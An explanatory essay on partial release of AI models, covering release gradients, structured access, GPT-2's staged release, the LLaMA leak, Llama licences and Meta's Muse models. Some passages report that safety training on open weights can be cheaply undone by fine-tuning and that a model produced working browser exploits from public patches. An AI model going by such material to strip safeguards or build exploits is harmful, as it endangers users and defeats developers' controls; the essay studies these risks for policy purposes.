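# Partial release of AI models: what companies share, what they hold back, and why

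## What can be shared and what can be held back

Partial release means giving some people some access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model while withholding parts of it, blocking some of its abilities or excluding some users. Anyone who uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is using a partly released model, because OpenAI provides the model's answers without releasing the model itself. People began debating the practice in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2, a program that writes text, in four sizes over nine months. Companies have since found many more ways to limit access to a model. By 2026, two customers using the same model on the same day could find different abilities blocked.

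### The parts of a model

A developer trains a language model with software that processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. The final numbers are the model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the weights define how the model behaves and result from a very costly training process, which is why arguments about release are so often about them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run the model can use and alter it without asking anyone.

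The least a developer can publish is a paper that describes the model and reports test results. It can also open an app where people type requests and read answers, or an application programming interface (API), a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Both are forms of hosted access, because the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Some APIs let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without handling the weights. A developer can also give away the code for training and running the model, the training data, and the weights. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) add that documentation, safeguards and a licence can accompany any of these parts, and that each part divides further. For instance, a developer may publish the finished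 weights but withhold the versions it saved midway through training.

A model has open weights when anyone may download its weights, whether or not the data and code are public. The term "open source" implies more than open weights. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative says that people need more than the weights to use, study, share and modify a system. By this standard, many models that their makers call open source are only open-weight.

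Developers can also limit a release in ways other than choosing which parts of a model to share. They can publish small versions of a model and keep the largest, or delay the release. They can exclude people by age or country, or admit only those whose identity they have checked. They can also release the weights but keep the commercial rights, using a licence that allows research and forbids sale. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company Alibaba released the smaller models in its Qwen2 family under permissive licences and the larger ones under more restrictive licences.

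Withholding a model's ability in one field is harder, because much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in a program may want to fix the flaw or exploit it, and the request can look the same. Developers of hosted models often rely on a safeguard classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it rates as dangerous. Some developers send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, an arrangement known as a fallback.

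### Solaiman's six levels

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places releases on a six-level scale rather than classing them as either "open" or "closed", using systems from 2018 to 2022 as examples. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
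| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step, over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A page or app for typing requests | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API access | A connection for software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

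More open releases let outsiders examine a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over harm. More closed releases increase that control but concentrate power in a few rich companies. Solaiman also found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion weights mostly stayed near the open end of the range, while large companies tended to close their most powerful ones.

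One level, staged release, fits the scale badly because it is a movement along the scale rather than a position on it. The developer releases a model step by step and decides between steps whether to continue. Solaiman acknowledges this problem when she classifies GPT-2 by its original release method but adds that by 2023 it might count as downloadable. Staged release can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after hosting began.

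Solaiman treats the choice between gated and public access separately, since a developer can gate an app, an API or a download. In her account, gating is weakest for weights that approved applicants can download. Researchers share files within their circles, and the developer cannot see who passes on copies. She still considers the gate worthwhile, which seems fair if the aim is to slow a model's spread, though it is a poor way to prevent it.

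### Structured access

A year earlier, Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford had argued for the middle of this scale in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the observation that a model is both a file and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on the file, but they can also use the tool without seeing the file. A developer can therefore keep the file and let people use the tool through an interface that allows only certain uses.

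He prefers this to publishing some information and hiding the rest because know-how does not divide neatly into harmless and harmful parts. Users need a certain amount of information to run the software at all, and once they have it they can use the software for anything. Researchers at Microsoft met this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code, which produces text. Users could not run the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete version.

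Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purpose and how often. With GPT-3, for example, OpenAI allowed extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model to remove its safeguards or building a copy without them. The two sets depend on each other, because a user who can make an unrestricted version can avoid the rules on use. Shevlane already mentioned the possibility of tiered access, in which different groups of users get different models or safeguards at the same time.

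Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He answers that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also argues that wide availability does not always help weaker parties, since an employee, for example, cannot use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss at work. These points weaken the claim that publishing a model makes it democratic, but they do little to justify leaving the decision with a company. Shevlane concedes that only outside governance, by regulators or independent bodies, would distribute the power that structured access gives to developers.

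### Why nobody can recall published weights

Both schemes rest on the fact that a company has more control over a model it hosts than over copies people download. The host can watch how people use the model, limit the number of requests, close an account, quickly strengthen a safeguard or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, calls the loss permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A developer can still take the file off its website, which makes new copies harder to find, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

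Developers commonly train a model to decline harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can reverse that training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning with no harmful intent weakened a model's safety behaviour, and standard tests often missed the change. Fine-tuning through an API can also strip protections, but the provider has a chance to detect the attempt and cut off the customer.

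Technical locks on downloaded models exist. Shevlane describes weights that work only with a secret key, and networks built so that any retraining ruins their performance. But he calls controlling software on someone else's computer "an uphill struggle".

A hosted model can still be copied. Someone can steal the weights, or a rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. Limiting the number of requests slows distillation. The developer's control also makes access less secure for users, because the developer can change a hosted model without notice or withdraw it. According to AISI, open weights give users a base that no provider can alter or retire, and users can run it privately without sending data to anyone.

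A developer unsure about releasing a model's weights can host the model first and publish the weights later, but once the weights are public it cannot go back to offering only hosted access. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then an API or a test page, and the weights once people understand the model's safety better.

### From one scale to four questions

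A model's position on the scale gives only a rough idea of who can use it, even at the open end. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability, whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, whether a given person can use it. Accessibility depends on resources such as hardware and money, on technical usability, and on utility, for example whether the model works in the user's language. They illustrate the need for resources with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published. Users who wanted to run it on their own hardware needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before buying any servers, and about $300,000 to run it at full numerical precision. Most people who wanted to use the model therefore had to use a hosted copy, which cost $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input through an API.

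A closed model behind a simple text box can reach more people, including dangerous ones, than an open model that needs a rack of processors to run. In a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman described ChatGPT as extraordinarily accessible although its weights are closed, and recalled that an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 had used it to work on his plan.

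Other measures share the weakness of Solaiman's scale. Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts to define openness into gradients, scores (such as seven out of ten) and yes-or-no definitions. All of them describe what is released, so they work poorly when access depends on who the user is. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put one underlying model under different safeguards. The public version blocked help with both hacking and biology. Chosen cyber defenders got a version with the hacking block lifted, and a planned version for selected biologists would lift only the biology block. All three versions are hosted, so they sit at the same point on Solaiman's scale, and it makes no sense to ask whether the defenders' version is more open than the biologists'.

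Toh and Jain similarly separate the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may obtain a capability and on what terms. They want regulators to settle the second question by sorting systems into three tiers, but one can accept the distinction without accepting the proposal. A fuller description of any release covers what the developer shares (abilities as well as parts), who receives it, when and in what order, and on what conditions.

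Take an invented company, Northlight, and its invented model Heron.

Northlight offers Heron through an app and an API. It publishes the weights of a small version, Heron Mini, but keeps the full model's weights, the code and the data private. A classifier blocks help with breaking into computers.

A developer can give some users more access than others. Security teams at 40 hospitals and power companies get Heron without the block that applies to the public. They get it through a trusted access programme, in which the developer verifies users and then gives them abilities it blocks for everyone else.

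*When.* The security teams start in January and the public in April. The weights of Heron Mini follow in June.

The conditions depend on the type of access. The teams must prove who they are and let Northlight keep records of their requests. The public pays by use. The licence for Heron Mini forbids commercial products.

Heron occupies four of Solaiman's levels at once. The teams' lead time is the period in which chosen users have an ability before others can get its equal. It does not end in April, because the public version lacks that ability. If a rival publishes equally strong open weights in September, the lead time ends after eight months, without any action by Northlight. If Northlight changes its mind in December, it can close the app, the API and the programme, but it cannot take back Heron Mini.

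### Terms from computer security

The hospitals in the example want Heron for security work, which has its own terms. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner does not want. It is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know of it or has had no time to repair it. An exploit is a program or a series of steps that uses the vulnerability to break in. A patch is the maker's repair, and it protects only the machines it is installed on. In a penetration test, an organisation has specialists attack its own systems to find the weak points before a criminal does.

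Patches also carry a risk, since an attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Ament and colleagues describe giving an AI model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only a single click from the victim.

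## GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a program trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. It could continue any opening a user typed, sometimes for a page or more. About half its attempts read reasonably well on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and released a paper and a much smaller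 model.

### How a refusal became a schedule

In February, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months, but it published no release timetable. It announced a "staged release" only in May, when it released a second size. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", though it had first made that plan public in May.

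| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A model-sharing agreement and a technical report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

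Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's early posts give different parameter counts for the same three smaller models: 117, 345 and 762 million.

The four models belonged to one family, so the smaller ones gave a preview of the larger ones. OpenAI wanted people to have time to study each size, debate its effects and see how it was used before the next one came out. This works if problems appear in a mild form in small models before they become serious in larger ones, which was a reasonable guess because GPT-2 wrote more coherently as its size increased.

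In May, OpenAI also said it believed that many others could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter one, which it thought riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model. This kind of reason can justify releasing even a harmful model, because the release makes less difference once others have equivalents. Other factors OpenAI listed included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the writing needed, and how strongly people wanted the models for useful purposes. It did not say how it weighed these factors, and it admitted that it remained uncertain about some of them.

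### The partners

In May OpenAI began sharing the two largest models privately with outside researchers. When it released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it reported having four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism, studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a specialised subject.

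The partners worked under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. OpenAI published the agreement so that other laboratories could copy it. There was also a secure sampling interface, an early form of hosted access.

OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or findings from its partners could change this plan.

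### What OpenAI learned at each step

The first Cornell figures came out in August. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles to show readers, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects the model and an editor working together. In the post releasing the third size of GPT-2, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

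To inform the decision on releasing the full model, Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of text from the three larger sizes on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote in November that the gain between the last two seemed low, which made it more inclined to release the full model.

That is a fair reading of how much the final release added to what anyone could already download, but a poor test of whether the text was too convincing to begin with. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could release a long series, each slightly more persuasive than the last, without ever asking whether the latest was acceptable. The scores also don't measure how many attempts it takes to get a good sample, which matters to someone who wants thousands of them. OpenAI thought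 misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable.

OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low for the program to work alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. Suppose that one in every hundred posts on a forum is machine-written, and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. Among a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI wanted detection to be combined with human judgement, data about where a text came from, and public education.

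The detection work also gave OpenAI its stated reason for publishing the large model, which was to help outside researchers build good detectors. Text from larger models was harder to recognise, but training a detector on it made the detector more accurate and robust, so researchers needed access to the large model. OpenAI also published its own detector, while conceding that anyone trying to evade detection could now practise against it.

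The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that wrote propaganda for each. They showed that extremists could do this but did not find any who had. Software was not good at spotting the resulting text, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating it. OpenAI knew all this when it released the full weights, after which it could not stop an extremist group from doing the same.

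OpenAI also monitored online forums and found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing. It found no working code, no instructions and no actual cases, and concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

How reassuring that is depends on who might misuse the model. Monitoring would probably have found amateurs who boast and trade tools in public. But a government propaganda office has no reason to discuss its plans on a forum, and OpenAI had no record of what people did with downloaded copies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and in May it had already included experts' guesses about "unobservable uses" among its reasons.

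### Publicity stunt or test case

An argument began at once, partly about OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, recounts a dispute on Twitter and Reddit and a burst of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Some critics thought OpenAI wanted the coverage. They could point out that it had published striking, hand-picked samples while withholding the model that others needed to check how typical those samples were. OpenAI was open about this and said it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. Outsiders could not test that claim in February, but by May they could to a degree, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 texts from each model at each setting it had used, including the sizes it was still withholding.

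The charge of harming open research is easier to assess. Researchers at the time commonly adapted large models trained by others to tasks such as answering questions. Without the weights, they had to use a smaller model or pay to train the large one again. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that he was not ready to decide whether OpenAI should have released the model. He concentrated on the case for release because it had so far received the least thoughtful attention.

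OpenAI had defenders too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), also in The Gradient, argues that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This was a reply to people who thought the fuss was overdone because Photoshop had made fake pictures easy years earlier and society had coped. More broadly, the essay argues that AI research can continue safely only if researchers get used to thinking about misuse before they publish.

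The later months of the delay make more sense as practice for releasing stronger models than as protection against GPT-2, and OpenAI's own defence was close to this. In February it had said that AI researchers would eventually have to decide when to hold results back, a question biologists and computer security researchers had long been debating, and that it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study. By November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2, so holding back the full version could hardly protect anyone. OpenAI finished the schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

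Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, has since become warier of part of this reasoning. Looking back in 2024, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and against giving governments powers they would not hand back. He still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

### The people who built it anyway

OpenAI never expected to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. In February it wrote that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, and that withholding the weights would only limit how many could do so at first and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none of them had yet published a full-size model.

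Several other developers also held back their larger models. The best known case was GROVER, a system for writing news articles, similar in design to GPT-2, from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They found that people could rate its articles as more plausible than propaganda written by humans. Although they argued that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, they withheld the largest versions at first, in a staged release like OpenAI's. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot from the smaller GPT-2 models, decided not to release a large one. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, saying that this matched what others had made public.

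Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly ended the restriction in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he reported that he had trained a full-size copy after about 200 hours of work, though he had never used this kind of model before. He spent between €600 and €800, and Google lent him the expensive processors through a programme for researchers. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He then changed his mind, explaining in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his copy was imperfect but others might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

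After the August release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues chose to publish their own 1.5-billion-parameter model, including its weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, they estimated that the computing, which Google again provided, would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They reported that their model predicted words about as well as the original on most test texts. The students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had shown it was not. They also repeated the GROVER paper's argument that defenders needed such models to recognise fake text.

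The students also borrowed GROVER's code and found that most of the code and settings needed little change. The GROVER team had withheld the weights of its largest model but published software that made OpenAI's largest model easier to rebuild. Each lab had judged its own release with some care, but the students could combine what the two had published.

So the full-size model had a head start of a little over six months. Leahy's retreat suggests that an appeal to shared norms can persuade someone with no legal or commercial reason to comply. The Brown release shows the limit of such appeals, which fail if even one person able to copy the model refuses. OpenAI conceded in November that motivated people could replicate language models without its help. The lack of visible misuse during those months does not settle whether the delay was worthwhile, since it could mean that the delay worked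 or that GPT-2 was never good enough to be worth misusing.

The students also replaced the data OpenAI had withheld, rebuilding the collection of web pages from OpenAI's description and publishing it as OpenWebText. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The smallest GPT-2 can now be made quickly and cheaply too. Willison (2024) describes software by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains it from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

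### Who picks the first users

OpenAI had chosen its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, treats this as a general weakness of staged release. A developer that picks its early users may be suspected of favouring friends or protecting its product's reputation, and those users may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The report proposes that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose the early users instead, drawing them from a wide range of disciplines and parts of society.

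Fear of unflattering results does not seem to have had much effect in GPT-2's case, since OpenAI reported Middlebury's finding about propaganda even though it was not good publicity. But four universities and institutes are a narrow group. The Stanford researchers judged that the testing had revealed some of GPT-2's abilities and limitations but far from all of them, and that no private testing can replace examination by many independent people.

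Their board would decide who sees a model early, but the developer would still decide whether to move to the next stage, which was the more consequential choice in 2019. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests a board that could also review individual releases, as hospital committees review experiments on patients, but adds that much depends on whether the company has to obey the board.

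The meaning of "staged release" has changed since OpenAI introduced the term. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses it to describe releasing a single model in steps. The developer first offers the model through an API while testing it for dangerous abilities, then publishes the weights if it is confident that the risk is minimal. OpenAI published the weights of a GPT-2 model at every stage, so if a stage went badly, it could only withhold the larger models.

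## Meta's Llama: from weights on application to a closed flagship

OpenAI limited which sizes of GPT-2 it released but let anyone download those. In February 2023, Meta instead limited who could download its language model LLaMA. It offered the weights in four sizes at once, but only to researchers who applied, and someone leaked them within about a week. Meta has changed its approach several times since. By late 2026, it was giving some models away while offering its strongest ones only through hosted services.

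| Date | Model | Who could get the weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Almost anyone | Rules on use; the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2, versions that read images | Almost anyone outside the European Union | Much the same as for Llama 2 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | Hosted access, with an API for selected partners |
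| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | A standard open-source licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts the licence | Limits on commercial use |

### A week behind the gate

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that few researchers could study large language models because training and running them cost so much, and that this slowed work on bias, toxic answers and false statements. LLaMA was fairly small for its abilities (the largest version had 65 billion parameters), so people with modest equipment could experiment with it. Meta also wanted "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", so it chose a non-commercial licence and gave the weights only to approved applicants. They applied through a form linked from the research paper, and Meta decided case by case, considering people from universities, governments, civil society and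 industrial laboratories.

It is unclear how closely Meta examined the applications. The Decoder cites Reddit users who claimed that Meta granted access without asking many questions, but this is hearsay.

On 3 March someone posted a torrent for the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent is a small file that lets people download something from one another's computers without a central website. Meta did not deny the leak. It told the news site Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

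It also tried to remove copies. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its offshoots, 403 repositories in all. That made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub, but people could still share the torrent.

### What the senators asked

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. In the US Senate letter (2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the weights spreading, and whether it had a policy on which models should stay private. They also asked whether Meta had considered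 offering an API, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on its own systems.

The question about an API was the hardest for Meta to dismiss. API access would have been enough for researchers measuring how often LLaMA gave biased answers, and Meta could have cut off anyone who abused it. But researchers studying why the model gave those answers might have needed to look inside it or retrain it in ways an API does not allow. Meta could have given the weights only to this second group and offered the first an API.

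The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had released a raw text predictor for research, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. But it supports the senators' view that Meta relied almost entirely on its application process to prevent misuse.

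VentureBeat reported that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science but otherwise declined to comment. Some experts told the site that the letter threatened open-source AI.

The harm the senators feared was mostly still a prediction. Days after the leak, the Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay pointing out that slightly weaker models had been available for years and that, although people had expected a wave of misuse, no cases had been documented outside research. This is a good argument against panic in March 2023, but it applies less to later models. It also depends on somebody noticing the misuse, and OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

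### Stable Diffusion and the arithmetic of leaks

Stability AI had run into the same problem the summer before with Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that over 10,000 people were testing a hosted version and making 1.7 million images a day. Meanwhile, researchers could apply for the weights. According to 80 Level, the developers had restricted the weights to research to prevent misuse.

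Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, by Solaiman's count, and also appeared on 4chan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records that users there reportedly made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" (Mind Matters, 2022). The company had always planned to publish the weights, and did so on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

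So Stability AI lost only a few days of control to the leak, and little protection. The public version came with a filter for undesirable images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as adjustable, and users could turn it off. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use.

Unlike people who used only the hosted version, every researcher approved to download the weights had a complete copy that they could leak.

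Each person approved to download the weights adds to the risk of a leak, whereas users with hosted access never receive the file. If each approved researcher independently has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the file on, deliberately or through carelessness, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 researchers and about 63% with 1,000. The developer can lower the risk by admitting fewer people or vetting them better, but both make the release less useful for the open research that justified it.

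### Llama 2 and the limits of a licence

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, rather than only to applicants it selected. Users could also build products with it. Meta published versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back a 34-billion-parameter version, explaining in its research paper that it had not had time to test it enough for harmful behaviour.

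Under the Llama 2 licence, users had to follow a policy that banned fraud, spam, weapons development and military uses, among other things. They could not use the model or its answers to improve a competing language model. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Only a handful of companies were that large. A start-up that passed the threshold later could keep using Llama 2.

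Meta relaxed its ban on using Llama to improve other models in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. Developers could now train other models on Llama's answers, but the name of any such model they distributed had to begin with "Llama".

Llama 3.2, released that September, included versions that could read images as well as text. Meta did not license those versions to people living in the European Union or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with them, and could download the text-only versions. Meta had said in advance that it would keep such models out of the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. It applied the same exclusion to Llama 4 in April 2025. These terms are one reason many people dispute Meta's description of Llama as open source, since open-source licences do not exclude users by size or country.

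A licence can restrain people whom the developer can identify and who have something to lose. A rival with 700 million users cannot secretly build Llama 2 into its main product, and a German carmaker's lawyers will read the clause about Europe. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks it, demand that they delete the model, and sue. It can also ask websites to remove copies, as it did with GitHub, although courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights.

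Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could not switch the model off. Days later, it announced that US defence agencies and their contractors were allowed to use Llama.

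Licences therefore protect a company's business much better than they prevent harm. Meta can easily watch the few firms covered by the clause about very large companies, but the bans on fraud and weapons apply to people who are already willing to break the law.

### Muse Spark: the weights stay at Meta

Zuckerberg continued to argue for publishing weights. In a 2024 post quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and said it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also argued that Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost a company that did.

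Mark Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He said superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns. Meta had also hired an expensive new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after Llama received what Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls a middling reaction.

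Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without open weights. It planned to offer an API to selected partners in a private preview and said it might open later versions, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

In August, Zuckerberg attributed the gap in open releases to timing. Meta would resume them "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", he wrote, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says that Meta had begun to favour models it could keep to itself and charge for. Both explanations can be true, but the second undercuts Zuckerberg's 2024 business case for open release, because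 customers who pay Meta for access to a model could stop paying if it published the weights.

### Muse Glimmer and the return of open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. Meta distilled it from its larger Muse models (Hugging Face, 2026) and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence without Llama's limits on company size or location. Meta also promised to release an open version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

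Zuckerberg set out his reasons in a 6,500-word essay the same day. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) describes the Chinese models as getting uncomfortably close to the best American systems. He also asked Washington to ease restrictions on training data. Some users had a practical reason to want open weights too. Hugging Face had said in July that it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against an attack because closed models restricted security work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

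The essay also included a safeguard on Meta's own decisions. Independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. That is more oversight than Meta had in 2023, when the senators asked who had made the decision on LLaMA. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors, so it is unclear how firmly they would resist a release he wanted.

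Several commentators doubted his motives. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the announcement as another restart of a struggling strategy. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Zuckerberg simply wanted a place in the conversation, though it says Glimmer itself might suit businesses that want to keep their data private. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, objected to anyone building superintelligence yet, however widely it is shared. He told Fortune that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development.

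Meta released the weights of the larger model on 15 October, as it had promised, about six months after the closed launch of Muse Spark. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two Apple desktop computers can run the new model, which has 816 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B was half that size and needed a rack of specialised processors, so the hardware barrier to running large open models is falling.

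The claim in the title is Meta's own and covers only American models. In Meta's results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, below the 85 scored by the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, though Meta's model did better on a test of software tool use. Meta could therefore have argued, as OpenAI did with the second size of GPT-2, that others already had something comparable.

Because people would run the model outside Meta's control, the company gave it extra safety training. Users can still undo such training, though doing so would cost more than it did with Llama 2-Chat because this model is much larger. Meta reported that the model met its thresholds for release and published detailed results, but said the full evaluation report would follow, so outside experts will read it only after Meta can no longer recall the weights.

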